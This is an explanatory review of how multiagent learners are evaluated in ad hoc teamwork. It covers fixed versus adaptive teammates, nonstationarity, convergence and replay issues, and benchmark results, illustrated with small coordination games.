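# Evaluating multiagent learners when every agent adapts: nonstationarity and the limits of tests with fixed-behaviour teammates

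## What an ad hoc team test measures

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on a strategy beforehand. Examples include rescue robots from different manufacturers working at the same earthquake site and strangers playing pick-up football. Research on the problem concentrates on a single agent, the only team member its developers control. They test how well it cooperates by placing it in teams of strangers and recording what the teams achieve. Researchers call this agent the ego agent, the learner or the focal agent; here, "tested agent" covers all three.

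Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, characterise ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions. The agents have had no chance to coordinate in advance, the tested agent cannot change its teammates' policies, and all the agents share an objective, although some teammates may also have goals of their own. Mirsky and colleagues explicitly allow teammates to learn, as footballers do with practice, but the tested agent does not control how they learn. Most tests nevertheless use teammates whose behaviour never changes.

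### A small coordination game

Suppose two robots have to carry 20 crates out of a room with two doors. For each crate, each robot chooses the left or right door without seeing the other's choice. The team earns 10 points if both go left, 6 if both go right and nothing if they split up. After each crate, each robot sees what the other chose. This is a repeated game because the same players face the same choice again and again.

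A policy is a rule that uses what an agent has observed to determine its action, or the probability of each action. "Always go left" is a policy, and so is "do what the partner did last time". A learning algorithm is a procedure for changing a policy based on experience, for instance by keeping an average score for each door and favouring the door with the higher average.

A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected return with a given partner. If the partner goes left with probability p every time, whatever happens, then going left earns an average of 10p points per crate and going right earns 6(1 − p). Left is the best response when p is above 0.375, and right when p is below it. "Both left" and "both right" are also conventions, which are joint ways to do the task that work only if the partners choose compatible parts. The left-hand convention earns more points, but a robot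 that keeps going left with a partner that always goes right earns nothing.

### The 2010 evaluation procedure

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) set ad hoc teamwork as a challenge to AI researchers and proposed a way to compare two candidate agents, a0 and a1. The comparison needs a domain D of tasks, a pool A of potential teammates, a score s(B, d) that a team B earns when it performs task d once, and a minimum acceptable score, s_min. The pool must be competent, meaning that for every agent in it and every task, some team from the pool that includes that agent has an expected score of at least s_min.

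1. Sample a task d from D.
2. Draw a random team B of two or more agents from the pool, subject to E[s(B, d)] ≥ s_min.
3. Remove one randomly chosen member of B.
4. Put a0 in the empty place, run the task and add the score to a0's total. Do the same with a1.
5. Repeat from step 1. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc team player.

The threshold in step 2 excludes hopeless teams, since the remaining members formed a viable team before the removal. Both candidates face the same task with the same remaining teammates, so a lucky or unlucky draw affects them alike. Stone and colleagues assume that the candidates know the domain and the pool but not which teammates they have drawn. The pool can be infinite, in which case knowing it means knowing some limits, such as that no teammate moves faster than two metres per second.

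The crate game shows how much the test's result depends on the pool of partners. One candidate always goes left. The other, the follower, goes right with the first crate and, with each later crate, repeats its partner's previous choice. The table gives each candidate's points over 20 crates with three different partners.

| Partner | Always-left candidate | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 200 | 190 |
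| Always goes right | 0 | 120 |
| Copier: goes right first, then repeats the candidate's previous choice | 190 | 120 |

In a pool where half the robots always go left and half always go right, with s_min at 100 points, two left-goers earn 200 together and two right-goers earn 120, so both pairs qualify. A mixed pair earns nothing and never enters the test. Each candidate is therefore equally likely to meet a left-goer or a right-goer, and the follower averages 155 points to the always-left candidate's 100. If left-goers make up more than about 92% of the partners drawn, the always-left candidate scores higher, because the follower wastes the first crate with every left-goer. In a pool of copiers, the always-left candidate beats the follower by 190 points to 120. Copiers are competent partners too, since two of them earn 120 points together.

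Stone and colleagues state this dependence in the test's conclusion, which is that one agent is better than another in a domain "over the set of possible teammates A". *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library with a standard set of test teammates, uses a modern form of the procedure that scores an agent by its average return with held-out partners, which were not used in its training. The library's benchmark study shows the same dependence in practice. A training method called COLE was frequently the weakest. It did best with teammates produced by one particular learning algorithm, probably because its own training partners resembled them. COLE would have looked stronger if the test had used only such teammates.

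If a teammate plays a fixed strategy, even a random one, the tested agent should learn the strategy and play the best response. Stone and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the problem can become "quite intricate" once the teammate may itself adapt, even in a repeated game with a shared payoff. The copier illustrates one reason. It starts by going right, and an agent that merely matches what it sees will also go right, earning 6 points a crate. The best response is to go left from the start, which forfeits 6 points on the first crate but earns 10 on each of the other 19.

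### Fixed-behaviour, reactive and learning teammates

A fixed-behaviour teammate responds to the current task state by a rule that never changes and does not depend on how the tested agent has behaved. One such teammate in *JaxAHT* plays level-based foraging, a grid game in which agents collect food, sometimes jointly. It plans the order of the food items before the episode starts and then works through them. Another forager in the same set picks two squares beside each item and waits until the tested agent stands on one of them. Its behaviour is also fixed, because it responds to where the tested agent is now and treats an agent that has been unhelpful for 40 steps the same as one that has been helpful.

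A reactive teammate has a frozen policy that depends on the history of play, so its actions change with the tested agent's behaviour. For example, SmartBot, a hand-written program in *JaxAHT*, plays the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share a limited supply of hints. SmartBot's rules stay the same from game to game, but it tracks what the hints have revealed about each card, so it plays differently with a partner that hints well than with one that hints badly.

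A learning teammate updates its policy or value estimates during the test. Stone and colleagues describe an example from earlier work by Stone and Kraus, in which a teacher and a learner take turns pulling one of three levers with random payoffs. The teacher knows the average payoff of every lever. The learner does not, and it can pull only the two worse levers. It tries any lever it has not yet seen and otherwise pulls the one with the highest average so far. A teacher on its own would always pull the best lever, but with the learner watching, it may do better to pull a worse one. If the better of the learner's two levers happened to give a low payoff the first time, another pull by the teacher can raise its observed average and bring the learner back to it. Stone and colleagues call the learner's behaviour "fixed and known", but only its rule is fixed, and the averages it uses to choose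 a lever change with every pull.

Adaptive teammates are either reactive or learning, but the distinction depends partly on how they are described, since a learning algorithm written out in full is itself a fixed function from past events to actions. What the teammate stores and when that memory is cleared matter more to a tester. In the 2010 procedure, both candidates play with the same remaining teammates, and Stone and colleagues do not say whether a teammate's memory of a0 should be cleared before it plays with a1. This makes no difference with fixed-behaviour teammates, but a0 could train a learning teammate in ways that help or hurt a1.

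Usage in the literature varies. Mirsky and colleagues count flocking as a case with adaptive teammates because the tested agent's movements directly influence the flock, although they describe the flock's policy as fixed. A bird that steers only by its neighbours' current positions would have fixed behaviour in the sense given above.

Freezing a network's weights does not necessarily fix its behaviour. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The network's training opponents were simple tables of probabilities, drawn at random. Within a single episode of 100 rounds, it came to identify its opponent and switched to the best response. The researchers then froze the network and trained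 a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen network's adaptation, got it to cooperate on unfair terms and took the larger share of the reward. The frozen network's behaviour could still change because it received the record of play as input. Players in this game have conflicting interests, so the exploitation may not recur among teammates with a shared payoff, but any frozen network that receives its own history as input can change its behaviour in the same way.

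The phrase "fixed policy" in a methods section therefore does not always mean fixed behaviour. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) defines a policy over an agent's whole history of observations and actions, and *JaxAHT* has a similar definition. A teammate can be reactive even if such a policy never changes. *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* (Nigam, 2026) defines a teammate's policy as a function of the current state only, so a fixed policy in that paper does imply fixed behaviour.

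### Why fixed teammates became the usual choice

Fixed behaviour simplifies the mathematics. As Nigam points out, finding the best policy alongside fixed teammates is equivalent to solving a decision problem with a single agent, because the teammates become part of the environment. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, write this out for one teammate. If P(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability of moving from state s to s′ when the tested agent does a and the teammate does b, and the teammate does b with probability π(b | o) after observing o, then the tested agent faces the transition probabilities

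P_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) π(b | o).

As long as π stays put, so does P_π, and ordinary single-agent learning methods apply.

Fixing the teammate's behaviour also gives the tester a standard for judging scores. A low score may mean a poor tested agent or a weak teammate, so *JaxAHT* divides the return by what a best response to the same teammate would earn. In the crate game, the follower earns far fewer points with a right-goer than with a left-goer, but its normalised score is higher, at 120/120 = 1 compared with 190/200 = 0.95. For a few foraging programs, the best return is known exactly because someone can program the ideal partner. For most teammates, the library's developers train a new agent against that teammate alone for 10 million steps, try all the resulting agents with all the teammates, and keep the highest return for each teammate. Some agents in the benchmark still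 beat the supposed upper bound, and the developers had to raise it. The best return with a fixed teammate is therefore often an estimate, though a usable one.

Fixed teammates also make tests repeatable. Leibo and colleagues built over 80 test scenarios around groups of pre-trained agents. They compare these groups to the test images of ImageNet, a standard benchmark in computer vision, because researchers use them only for evaluation, never for training, and can therefore compare methods like for like. Jing and colleagues keep version-controlled files that specify the layouts, saved teammates and random seeds, so that another laboratory can run the same distribution of tasks. They also hold the teammate fixed because they want to know whether the tested agent can identify its partner from the history of play, and a partner that adapted at the same time would confound the answer.

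Fixed teammates also save computation, because they can be trained once and reused in every run. A teammate that learns during the test has to start afresh each time, and its learning takes further computation. Computation was a constraint for the *JaxAHT* benchmark, which left out the full version of Hanabi because tuning on it would have taken too much. The benchmark tried up to 140 settings for each combination of method and task, and in the final comparison the methods that generate their own training partners ran for 195 million steps on most tasks and 390 million on the hardest.

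### How common the assumption still is

Specialists described fixed teammates as the norm in 2022 and still do. Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, noted that research did not usually address teammates that learn or adapt over time, and Mirsky and colleagues judged that existing methods, with one notable exception, were not designed for such teammates. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, report that teammates in the field mostly follow simple hand-written rules or frozen, pre-trained policies. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, similarly criticise work on human-AI teams because training partners are typically static and researchers tend to assume that the human does not adapt in response to the agent.

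Several test protocols keep teammates' behaviour fixed. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that partners may adapt in general, but "strictly enforce" a fixed partner throughout the interaction. Nigam includes fixed teammates in the definition of the problem. *ReCollab* (2025) uses five fixed teammate policies and a library of best responses to them. Tests meant to approximate people often use fixed partners too. In both *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) and *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the fixed partner is a model that imitates recorded human play, although both also include a study with real participants.

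These descriptions and examples do not give a percentage. The nearest thing to a count comes from the related field of human-AI collaboration. Of the 50 works reviewed in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 23 are single-shot designs in which nobody adapts. The system adapts to the person in 8, the person adapts to the system in 12, and both adapt in only 7.

Researchers have studied adaptive teammates since at least 2012, when Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran a tournament among learning algorithms. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) briefly reviews the history of formal models, including two from 2021. One lets teammates' policies change within an episode, and the other lets them change only between episodes. Biswas and colleagues train their agent with adaptive partners and test it with new ones that also adapt.

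## What changes when teammates learn at the same time

When a teammate learns during a test, an agent can take the same action in the same state and see different rewards or transitions than before, even though the task has not changed. Researchers call this nonstationarity.

### Deriving the nonstationarity

The averaging formula given earlier for a fixed teammate also applies to one that learns, except that the teammate's policy now depends on time. Let π_t(b | s) be the probability that the teammate does b in state s at time t, and let r(s, a, b) be the team's reward when the tested agent does a. The reward function r and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b) describe the task and stay fixed, but the tested agent faces averages over what the teammate might do:

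r_t(s, a) = Σ_b π_t(b | s) r(s, a, b)

P_t(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_t(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

When the teammate's behaviour is fixed, we can drop the subscripts, which leaves the single-agent problem described earlier. This is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the average reward and the probability of each next state. Zhu and Lin (2025) prove in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* that an agent can then achieve a best response with a policy that depends only on the current state.

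If the teammate learns, the reward for a given action changes from one moment to the next by

r_{t+1}(s, a) − r_t(s, a) = Σ_b [π_{t+1}(b | s) − π_t(b | s)] r(s, a, b).

The difference is zero if the teammate's policy has not changed or if the reward does not depend on the teammate's actions. Otherwise it is generally nonzero. The same subtraction applies to the transition probabilities.

In the crate game, suppose the partner's chance of going left falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The average value of going left falls from 8 points to 2, the average for going right rises from 1.2 to 4.8, and the best response changes from left to right. Only the rewards change, because every crate presents the same choice. If the robots had to keep trying with the same crate until they chose the same door, the transitions would change too, because the probability that going left gets the crate out would fall from 0.8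 to 0.2.

An agent's score can therefore change even when its policy does not. For example, the always-left candidate's average drops from 8 points a crate to 2 although it follows the same policy. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes this point about expected return in general.

### How far an estimate lags behind

Learning agents usually estimate values from experience, and an estimate takes time to catch up. Suppose the tested agent keeps going left and estimates the chance that its partner will match it. After each crate it applies the update

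V ← V + 0.1 (x − V),

where x is 1 if the partner matched and 0 if it did not, and 0.1 is the learning rate. While the chance of a match is 0.8, V settles around 0.8. If the chance suddenly falls to 0.2, the expected estimate after n more crates is

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ.

That gives 0.74 after one crate, 0.55 after five and 0.41 after ten, which is still about twice the true value. The expected estimate takes 12 crates to fall below 0.375, the point at which right becomes the best response. An agent that followed this estimate would go left 12 more times, losing an average of 2.8 points per crate.

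The lag can be worse for an agent that keeps a separate average score for each door and updates only the door it used. Before the change, its averages are about 8 for left and 1.2 for right. Afterwards, the left-hand average falls towards 2, which is still above the outdated 1.2 for right. The agent needs a run of mismatches, or has to try the right-hand door deliberately, to discover that going right is now worth 4.8.

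A higher learning rate shortens the lag but makes the estimate noisier. At a rate of 0.5, the expected estimate falls to 0.275 after three crates. But with a partner that stays at 0.8, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.23, compared with 0.09 at a rate of 0.1, so the agent will often react to changes that have not happened.

The effect of the lag depends on how often the partner changes. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, hold every agent's policy fixed for K episodes and then update them all, so a smaller K means faster change. A tester who controls a learning teammate can likewise adjust the difficulty by changing how often the teammate updates.

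### What happens to convergence guarantees

Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and adjusts its estimates after every step. The estimates provably converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. The proof also assumes a stationary environment, and Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that the guarantee no longer holds without one. The shrinking learning rate then makes the estimates slow to adjust when the environment changes. A plain average that stands at 0.8 after 100 crates falls only to about 0.75 in the ten crates after the change, and takes about 186 crates to reach 0.41.

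Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents that ignore each other's learning may fail to converge in theory, outside a few special settings, but they can still perform satisfactorily in practice. The crate game suggests one reason. Once both robots reliably go left, neither gains by switching, so their policies stop changing and the nonstationarity ends. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, each player's adjustment gives the other a reason to adjust again.

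But shared payoffs do not ensure that learners settle. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) analyses coordination games in which each agent's learning makes it a noisy partner for the other. It finds that agents using standard learning permanently abandon the better convention once this noise crosses a threshold that depends on the game. In the crate game, the corresponding threshold is crossed when the partner's chance of going left drops below 0.375.

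Experiments with pairs of learners show some of this disturbance. *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (2022) found that a packet-forwarding agent converged faster and performed better when it learned alone than when a second agent was learning elsewhere in the network. Nonstationarity may not explain the whole gap, because the other node in the solo run already forwarded packets optimally and so was a better partner. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked how random a Q-learner's choices were over windows of 200 rounds. A lone learner's choices would become almost deterministic, but these did not come close. This is consistent with two learners continually disturbing each other, although the paper cautions that such a trace is not a test of stationarity.

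### What happens to stored experience

Many agents that use neural networks store past steps in a memory and train on random samples from it, a technique called experience replay. Each stored step records the outcome of an action under the teammate's policy at that time. In the crate game, an agent that trains on steps stored while its partner went left 80% of the time estimates the value of going left at 8 points, even if the partner now goes left only 20% of the time.

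Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried two remedies. The first weights each stored step by the probability that the teammate would take the same action now, divided by the probability when the step was stored. Steps in which the partner went left get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and steps in which it went right get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted value of going left is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 × 0 = 2, which is correct. The second labels each step with a "fingerprint", made up of the training iteration and the rate of random exploration at the time, so that the network can learn different values for different stages of its teammates' training.

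They tested both in small battles from the video game StarCraft, three marines against three and five against five, with a separate agent controlling each marine on the team. Agents with no replay memory did poorly throughout, and plain replay did better in every case despite the outdated data. In networks that had no memory within an episode, fingerprints greatly improved performance and the weights helped slightly. Networks that had this memory gained less, and neither remedy helped them in the three-marine battles. They could already infer roughly which stage of training a sample came from, for example from the many seemingly random moves that teammates make early in training.

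Neither remedy transfers directly to an ad hoc team, because the weights require the teammate's action probabilities and the fingerprint requires its stage of training, and an agent doesn't have this information about an unfamiliar teammate. The result for networks with memory is more encouraging, since it suggests that an agent can partly infer a teammate's stage of training by watching it.

### Changes the tested agent causes

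A teammate may change for reasons unrelated to the tested agent. For example, a robot with a failing battery may start to favour the nearer door whoever it works with. A teammate may also change in response to the tested agent, such as by going right more often after several failed attempts to meet on the left. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the drivers of the first kind of change passive, those of the second active, and a mixture of the two hybrid. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, use "endogenous non-stationarity" for changes in transitions or rewards that occur because other agents respond to the deployment of a policy.

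It usually takes more than one run to tell whether a teammate's changes depend on the tested agent's behaviour. A tester can run the teammate twice from the same state, with the same random seed, and pair it with a tested agent that behaves differently in the second run. If the teammate goes through the same sequence of policies both times, its changes do not depend on how those two agents behaved.

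The distinction matters because an agent can influence a partner that responds to it. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) illustrates this with a repeated game in which the players have different payoffs. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

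Down earns the row player one point more than Up whatever the column player does. But a column player that learns will answer repeated Down with Left and repeated Up with Right, so the row player ends up with 2 points a round from playing Down and 3 from playing Up. Down always has the higher r_t, so an agent that tracked r_t perfectly would still earn less than one that took the column player's learning into account. Shoham et al. conclude that learning cannot be separated from teaching when several agents adapt.

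In some experiments with changing partners, the agent cannot teach its partner because its behaviour has no effect on how the partner changes. Kim and colleagues describe earlier work by Al-Shedivat and others in which an agent faced an opponent that had trained only against copies of itself. After each interaction, the agent met a version of this opponent with one more step of the same training. A learning method that assumes this independence can fail when the agent's behaviour does affect the opponent's learning. In a simple two-player game of pure conflict, Kim and colleagues found that such a method made its agent worse as training went on. Their own method, which also calculates how the agent's present policy will alter the opponent's next update, converged to a winning strategy. This calculation needs the other agents' parameters during training, or an estimate of them.

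### Partners with limited memory

A reactive partner can look nonstationary just because the tested agent's state leaves out information. For example, the copier repeats the tested agent's previous choice, so an agent that ignores history finds that going left earns 10 points on some crates and nothing on others. The table adds the missing information to the state.

| State: tested agent's previous choice | Copier's choice | If the agent goes left | If the agent goes right |
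|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 10 points; next state is left | 0 points; next state is right |
| Right | Right | 0 points; next state is left | 6 points; next state is right |

This table never changes, so the agent again faces an ordinary Markov decision process. It can work out from the table that leading the copier to the left is worthwhile only if at least three crates remain.

Zhu and Lin prove the general result. Suppose the partner's policy depends on the current state and on h, the record of the last K rounds. Adding h to the state gives

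r(h, s, a) = Σ_b π(b | h, s) r(s, a, b),

which has no t in it. The transition probabilities work in the same way, with the oldest round dropping out of h as the newest comes in. The tested agent needs to remember no more than K rounds to play a best response, and with several teammates it needs only as many as the one with the longest memory.

The enlarged state can still be impractical. With two doors and two robots, each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 1,024 possible records of five rounds and over a million of ten. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) considers partners that respond only to the learner's own past actions, as the copier does. For these partners, the state needs to include only those actions, so there are just 1,024 possible records of ten rounds. The learner also already knows how its own choices will update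 the record.

The result also assumes that the tested agent knows which partner it has. An ad hoc team agent typically does not, even if it knows every type it might meet. Zhu and Lin show that when a partner is drawn at random from several limited-memory types, the best response may need more than any fixed length of memory and is hard to compute. Evidence about the partner's type can come from any earlier round, including rounds the partner no longer takes into account.

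### Partners that use the whole history

The same device helps little with a teammate that learns from the complete history. Adding that history to the state formally produces a Markov decision process, but the history grows with every round, so no state occurs twice in a run and the agent cannot average over repeated visits. Resetting the teammate between runs allows histories to recur, but the crate game has about a trillion possible histories after 20 crates.

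Fictitious play, a learning rule from 1951, shows what this means in practice. A player using it counts its partner's past actions, treats their frequencies as the probabilities of the partner's next action, and plays a best response. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, apply it to a game with these payoffs:

| | Partner plays b1 | Partner plays b2 | Partner plays b3 |
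|---|---|---|---|
| Tested agent plays a1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tested agent plays a2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the tested agent has played a1 for n rounds and then a2 for m rounds. The partner expects 2n/(n + m) from b1, 2m/(n + m) from b2 and 1 from b3. It keeps playing b1 while m is less than n. All three options tie when m equals n, and b2 is the only best response once m exceeds n. If the partner stays with b1 in a tie, the tested agent has to play a2 for n + 1 rounds, earning nothing, before the partner switches.

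An agent that gives a2 a trial of n/2 rounds therefore sees an average payoff of 0, although a2 would earn 2 a round in the long run. A longer trial does not solve the problem in general, because n can be larger still. The guarantees for several algorithms assume that some fixed trial length is always enough, and Loftin and Oliehoek use this example to show that fictitious play violates that assumption. They also prove that no learning algorithm can cooperate reliably with every member of a broader class of adaptive partners.

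The wait is shorter if the new convention has a higher reward, but it still grows with the length of the history. If both robots in the crate game have gone right for n crates and the tested agent then goes left for m crates, a partner using fictitious play switches to the left once 10m is greater than 6n. The table shows for how many crates the tested agent must go left alone, and how many crates it takes in total before leading the partner to the left has produced more total reward than staying on the right.

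| Earlier crates on the right | Crates going left alone | Crates before leading pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 18 |
| 100 | 61 | 153 |
| 1,000 | 601 | 1,503 |

In a test of 100 further crates, leading would raise the score if the teammate started with 10 crates of experience on the right, but lower it if the teammate started with 100. A tester therefore needs to know how much experience a learning teammate already has, as well as which algorithm it uses.

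Limiting the partner's memory removes the dependence on earlier play. If the partner counts only the last ten crates, it switches after the tested agent has gone left four times, however long both robots went right before. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, prove that memory makes a similar difference for an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's payoff. An algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round, relative to the best alternative and counting the other side's responses, shrinks towards zero if the other side's memory is bounded, but no algorithm can guarantee this if the memory is unbounded.

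### Five ways of handling nonstationarity

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five categories, in increasing order of sophistication. They call every other agent an "opponent", including cooperative ones.

| Category | Assumption about the partner | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Its strategy is stationary throughout | Q-learning, fictitious play |
| Forget | It may change, and recent behaviour is a better guide than old behaviour | WoLF-PHC, sliding-window averages |
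| Respond to target opponents | It belongs to a class specified in advance | Minimax-Q, hidden-mode models |
| Learn opponent models | It switches between stationary strategies, with enough time between switches to learn each one | RL-CD, MDP-CL |
| Theory of mind | It reasons about the agent that is modelling it | Level-k reasoning, interactive POMDPs |

Fictitious play is in the "ignore" category even though it learns, because it treats its partner's past actions as draws from one unchanging distribution. When two such learners play each other, that assumption is false for as long as both are still adjusting.

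An agent can forget simply by averaging over a recent window. WoLF-PHC, a variant of Q-learning named after "win or learn fast", switches between two learning rates, a fast one when it is doing worse than its own average policy would and a slow one when it is doing better. Its designers aimed for convergence when it plays copies of itself, but Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that it loses its convergence guarantees when the other agent behaves differently. An ad hoc team agent usually has teammates that behave differently. Another algorithm in this category, R-max#, returns to situations it has not visited recently, in case the partner has changed its behaviour there. Such an agent would retry the right-hand door instead of relying on its outdated average of 1.2.

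Algorithms designed for a target class of partners can respond efficiently if the partner belongs to that class. Minimax-Q prepares for an opponent that tries to minimise the agent's reward, which is a poor description of a teammate. Hidden-mode models assume that the partner switches randomly among a fixed number of stationary modes, and the agent infers the current mode from its observations. Target-class algorithms are the largest of the five categories because guarantees are easier to prove for specific partners than for general ones. If a partner uses a strategy outside the class, the agent has no suitable response ready.

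Agents that learn models can start without such a list. MDP-CL explores at random for a set number of rounds, builds a model of the partner and plays the best response to it, while learning a second model from newer rounds. If the two models differ by more than a threshold, it treats the partner as having switched, discards both models and starts exploring again. RL-CD keeps its old models, so it can reuse one if the partner returns to an earlier strategy. This approach suits a partner that changes abruptly and then stays put, but not one that changes a little after every round, because learning a model requires a stable period.

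Theory-of-mind methods build up levels of reasoning from an assumed starting strategy. In the crate game, suppose a level-0 robot picks a door at random. A level-1 robot's best response is to go left, which earns 5 points on average, while going right earns 3. A level-2 robot, which expects partners at levels 0 and 1, also goes left. If level-0 robots instead go right 70% of the time, going right earns 4.2 points and going left earns 3, so the level-1 robot goes right. The assumed starting strategy can therefore determine which convention the agent expects. These methods also take a lot of computation. An interactive POMDP, which represents what each agent believes about the other's beliefs, requires solving on the order of M^ℓ single-agent problems for M models at each of ℓ levels. Researchers have studied theory-of-mind methods mostly in games that are played once, so there is less evidence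 about how they perform over a long series of interactions.

The categories do not separate predicting a partner from influencing one. For example, the target category includes Manipulator, an algorithm with a strategy that offers the other player a mutually beneficial arrangement and holds that player to its guaranteed minimum payoff if it refuses. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues propose that researchers also study how much nonstationarity an algorithm can tolerate without losing optimality and how much it induces in the agents around it. A test with fixed-behaviour teammates cannot measure either property.

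## Checking whether a score depends on fixed teammates

A simple matching game shows how much scores with fixed and adaptive teammates can differ. Two robots choose the left or right door 100 times, as in the crate game, but they earn 1 point whenever they choose the same door, whichever it is. They start at different doors, and from then on a copier repeats its partner's previous choice.

A copier that starts on the right, paired with a fixed partner that always goes left, misses the first round, then switches and matches in the other 99. Paired with a copier that starts on the left, it scores 0 because the two robots swap doors every round and never meet. Two copiers did better in the crate game only because both started on the right.

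A robot could instead copy its partner's last choice only half the time, at random, and otherwise repeat its own. With a fixed partner, each mismatched round has a 1/2 chance of being the last, so the expected number of mismatches is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and the robot scores about 98. When two of these robots play together, a mismatch is followed by a match if exactly one of them switches. The probability of that is also 1/2, so the score is again about 98. Once the robots match, copying and repeating produce the same choice, so they keep matching.

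The table gives the average scores over 100 rounds and adds a robot that never switches.

| Tested robot | With a fixed partner | With a copier | With a half-switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 99 | 0 | 98 |
| Half-switcher | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Never switches | 0 | 99 | 98 |

The copier ranks first in a test with fixed partners, one point ahead of the half-switcher, but last in a test with copiers, 98 points behind.

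More generally, if a robot switches with probability q after a mismatch, the chance of a match in the next round is q with a fixed partner and 2q(1 − q) with a partner of the same kind. At q = 0.9 the robot averages 98.9 points with a fixed partner and 94.4 with its own kind, so a little randomness prevents most of the loss. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) analyses games of this type and includes a protocol in which players alternate randomly between two choices. However, according to *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014), fictitious play is in general prone to miscoordination, particularly in self-play, even with fixes such as randomisation and tie-breaking rules.

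### How two adaptive agents fail together

Simultaneous switching, as with the two copiers, is one of four mechanisms that a test with fixed partners can miss.

Two agents can also each wait for the other to start. An agent that has learned to watch its partner and then follow does well with a partner that always starts on a task, losing a few steps while it waits. If the partner has learned the same habit, neither starts and the episode runs out of time.

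Early exploration can change what the partner does later. If two copiers are matched on the left and one tries the right-hand door once, each copies the other's last choice in the next round, so they swap doors and stay mismatched for the rest of the run. With a fixed partner, the same experiment lowers the score by 1 point. Learning partners also explore. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this the alter-exploration problem. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one explores at a given step is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 10%, that chance is 19% for two agents and 34% for four.

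Finally, an agent may follow a poor convention that its partner would have abandoned. In the original crate game, the follower got the best possible score with a right-goer, but only 120 of the 190 points available with the copier.

### NestRL: the same architectures with fixed and adaptive partners

Biswas and colleagues measured the difference in a version of Overcooked, a cooking game, with three recipes. Each recipe needs one ingredient from each side of a divided kitchen, so the two cooks must settle on the same recipe without communicating. They have 40 steps to deliver it. The fixed partners are three scripts, one for each recipe. The adaptive partners are neural networks that trained with those scripts and learned to follow whichever recipe the script was making. They are reactive teammates because their weights are frozen but they remember earlier episodes within a round of five.

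Agents trained the usual way, with scripted partners, succeeded in about 95% of episodes with fixed partners. With new adaptive partners, the five baseline methods succeeded in 35–56% of episodes. Biswas and colleagues then retrained the same architectures with a separate set of adaptive partners, which they call nested training, and the baselines' success rose to 68–92%. The table also shows how often each agent committed to a recipe before its partner did.

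| Architecture | Success, trained with fixed partners | Success, trained with adaptive partners | Committed first, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% | not reported |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% | 24%, 92% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% | 46%, 73% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% | 23%, 94% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% | 38%, 76% |
| NestRL's own | 63% | 82% | 45%, 80% |

Scores in the same row can be compared more reliably than scores in the same column, because each architecture was tested with its own ten held-out partners, built with that architecture. LIAMX's 92% and LILI's 68%, for example, come from different tests. The researchers also chose training and test partners that cooperate poorly with each other, which makes the test harder than if they had picked partners at random. Treating each partner as one observation, they reported significant improvements for four of the six architectures,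 but not for PACE or LILI.

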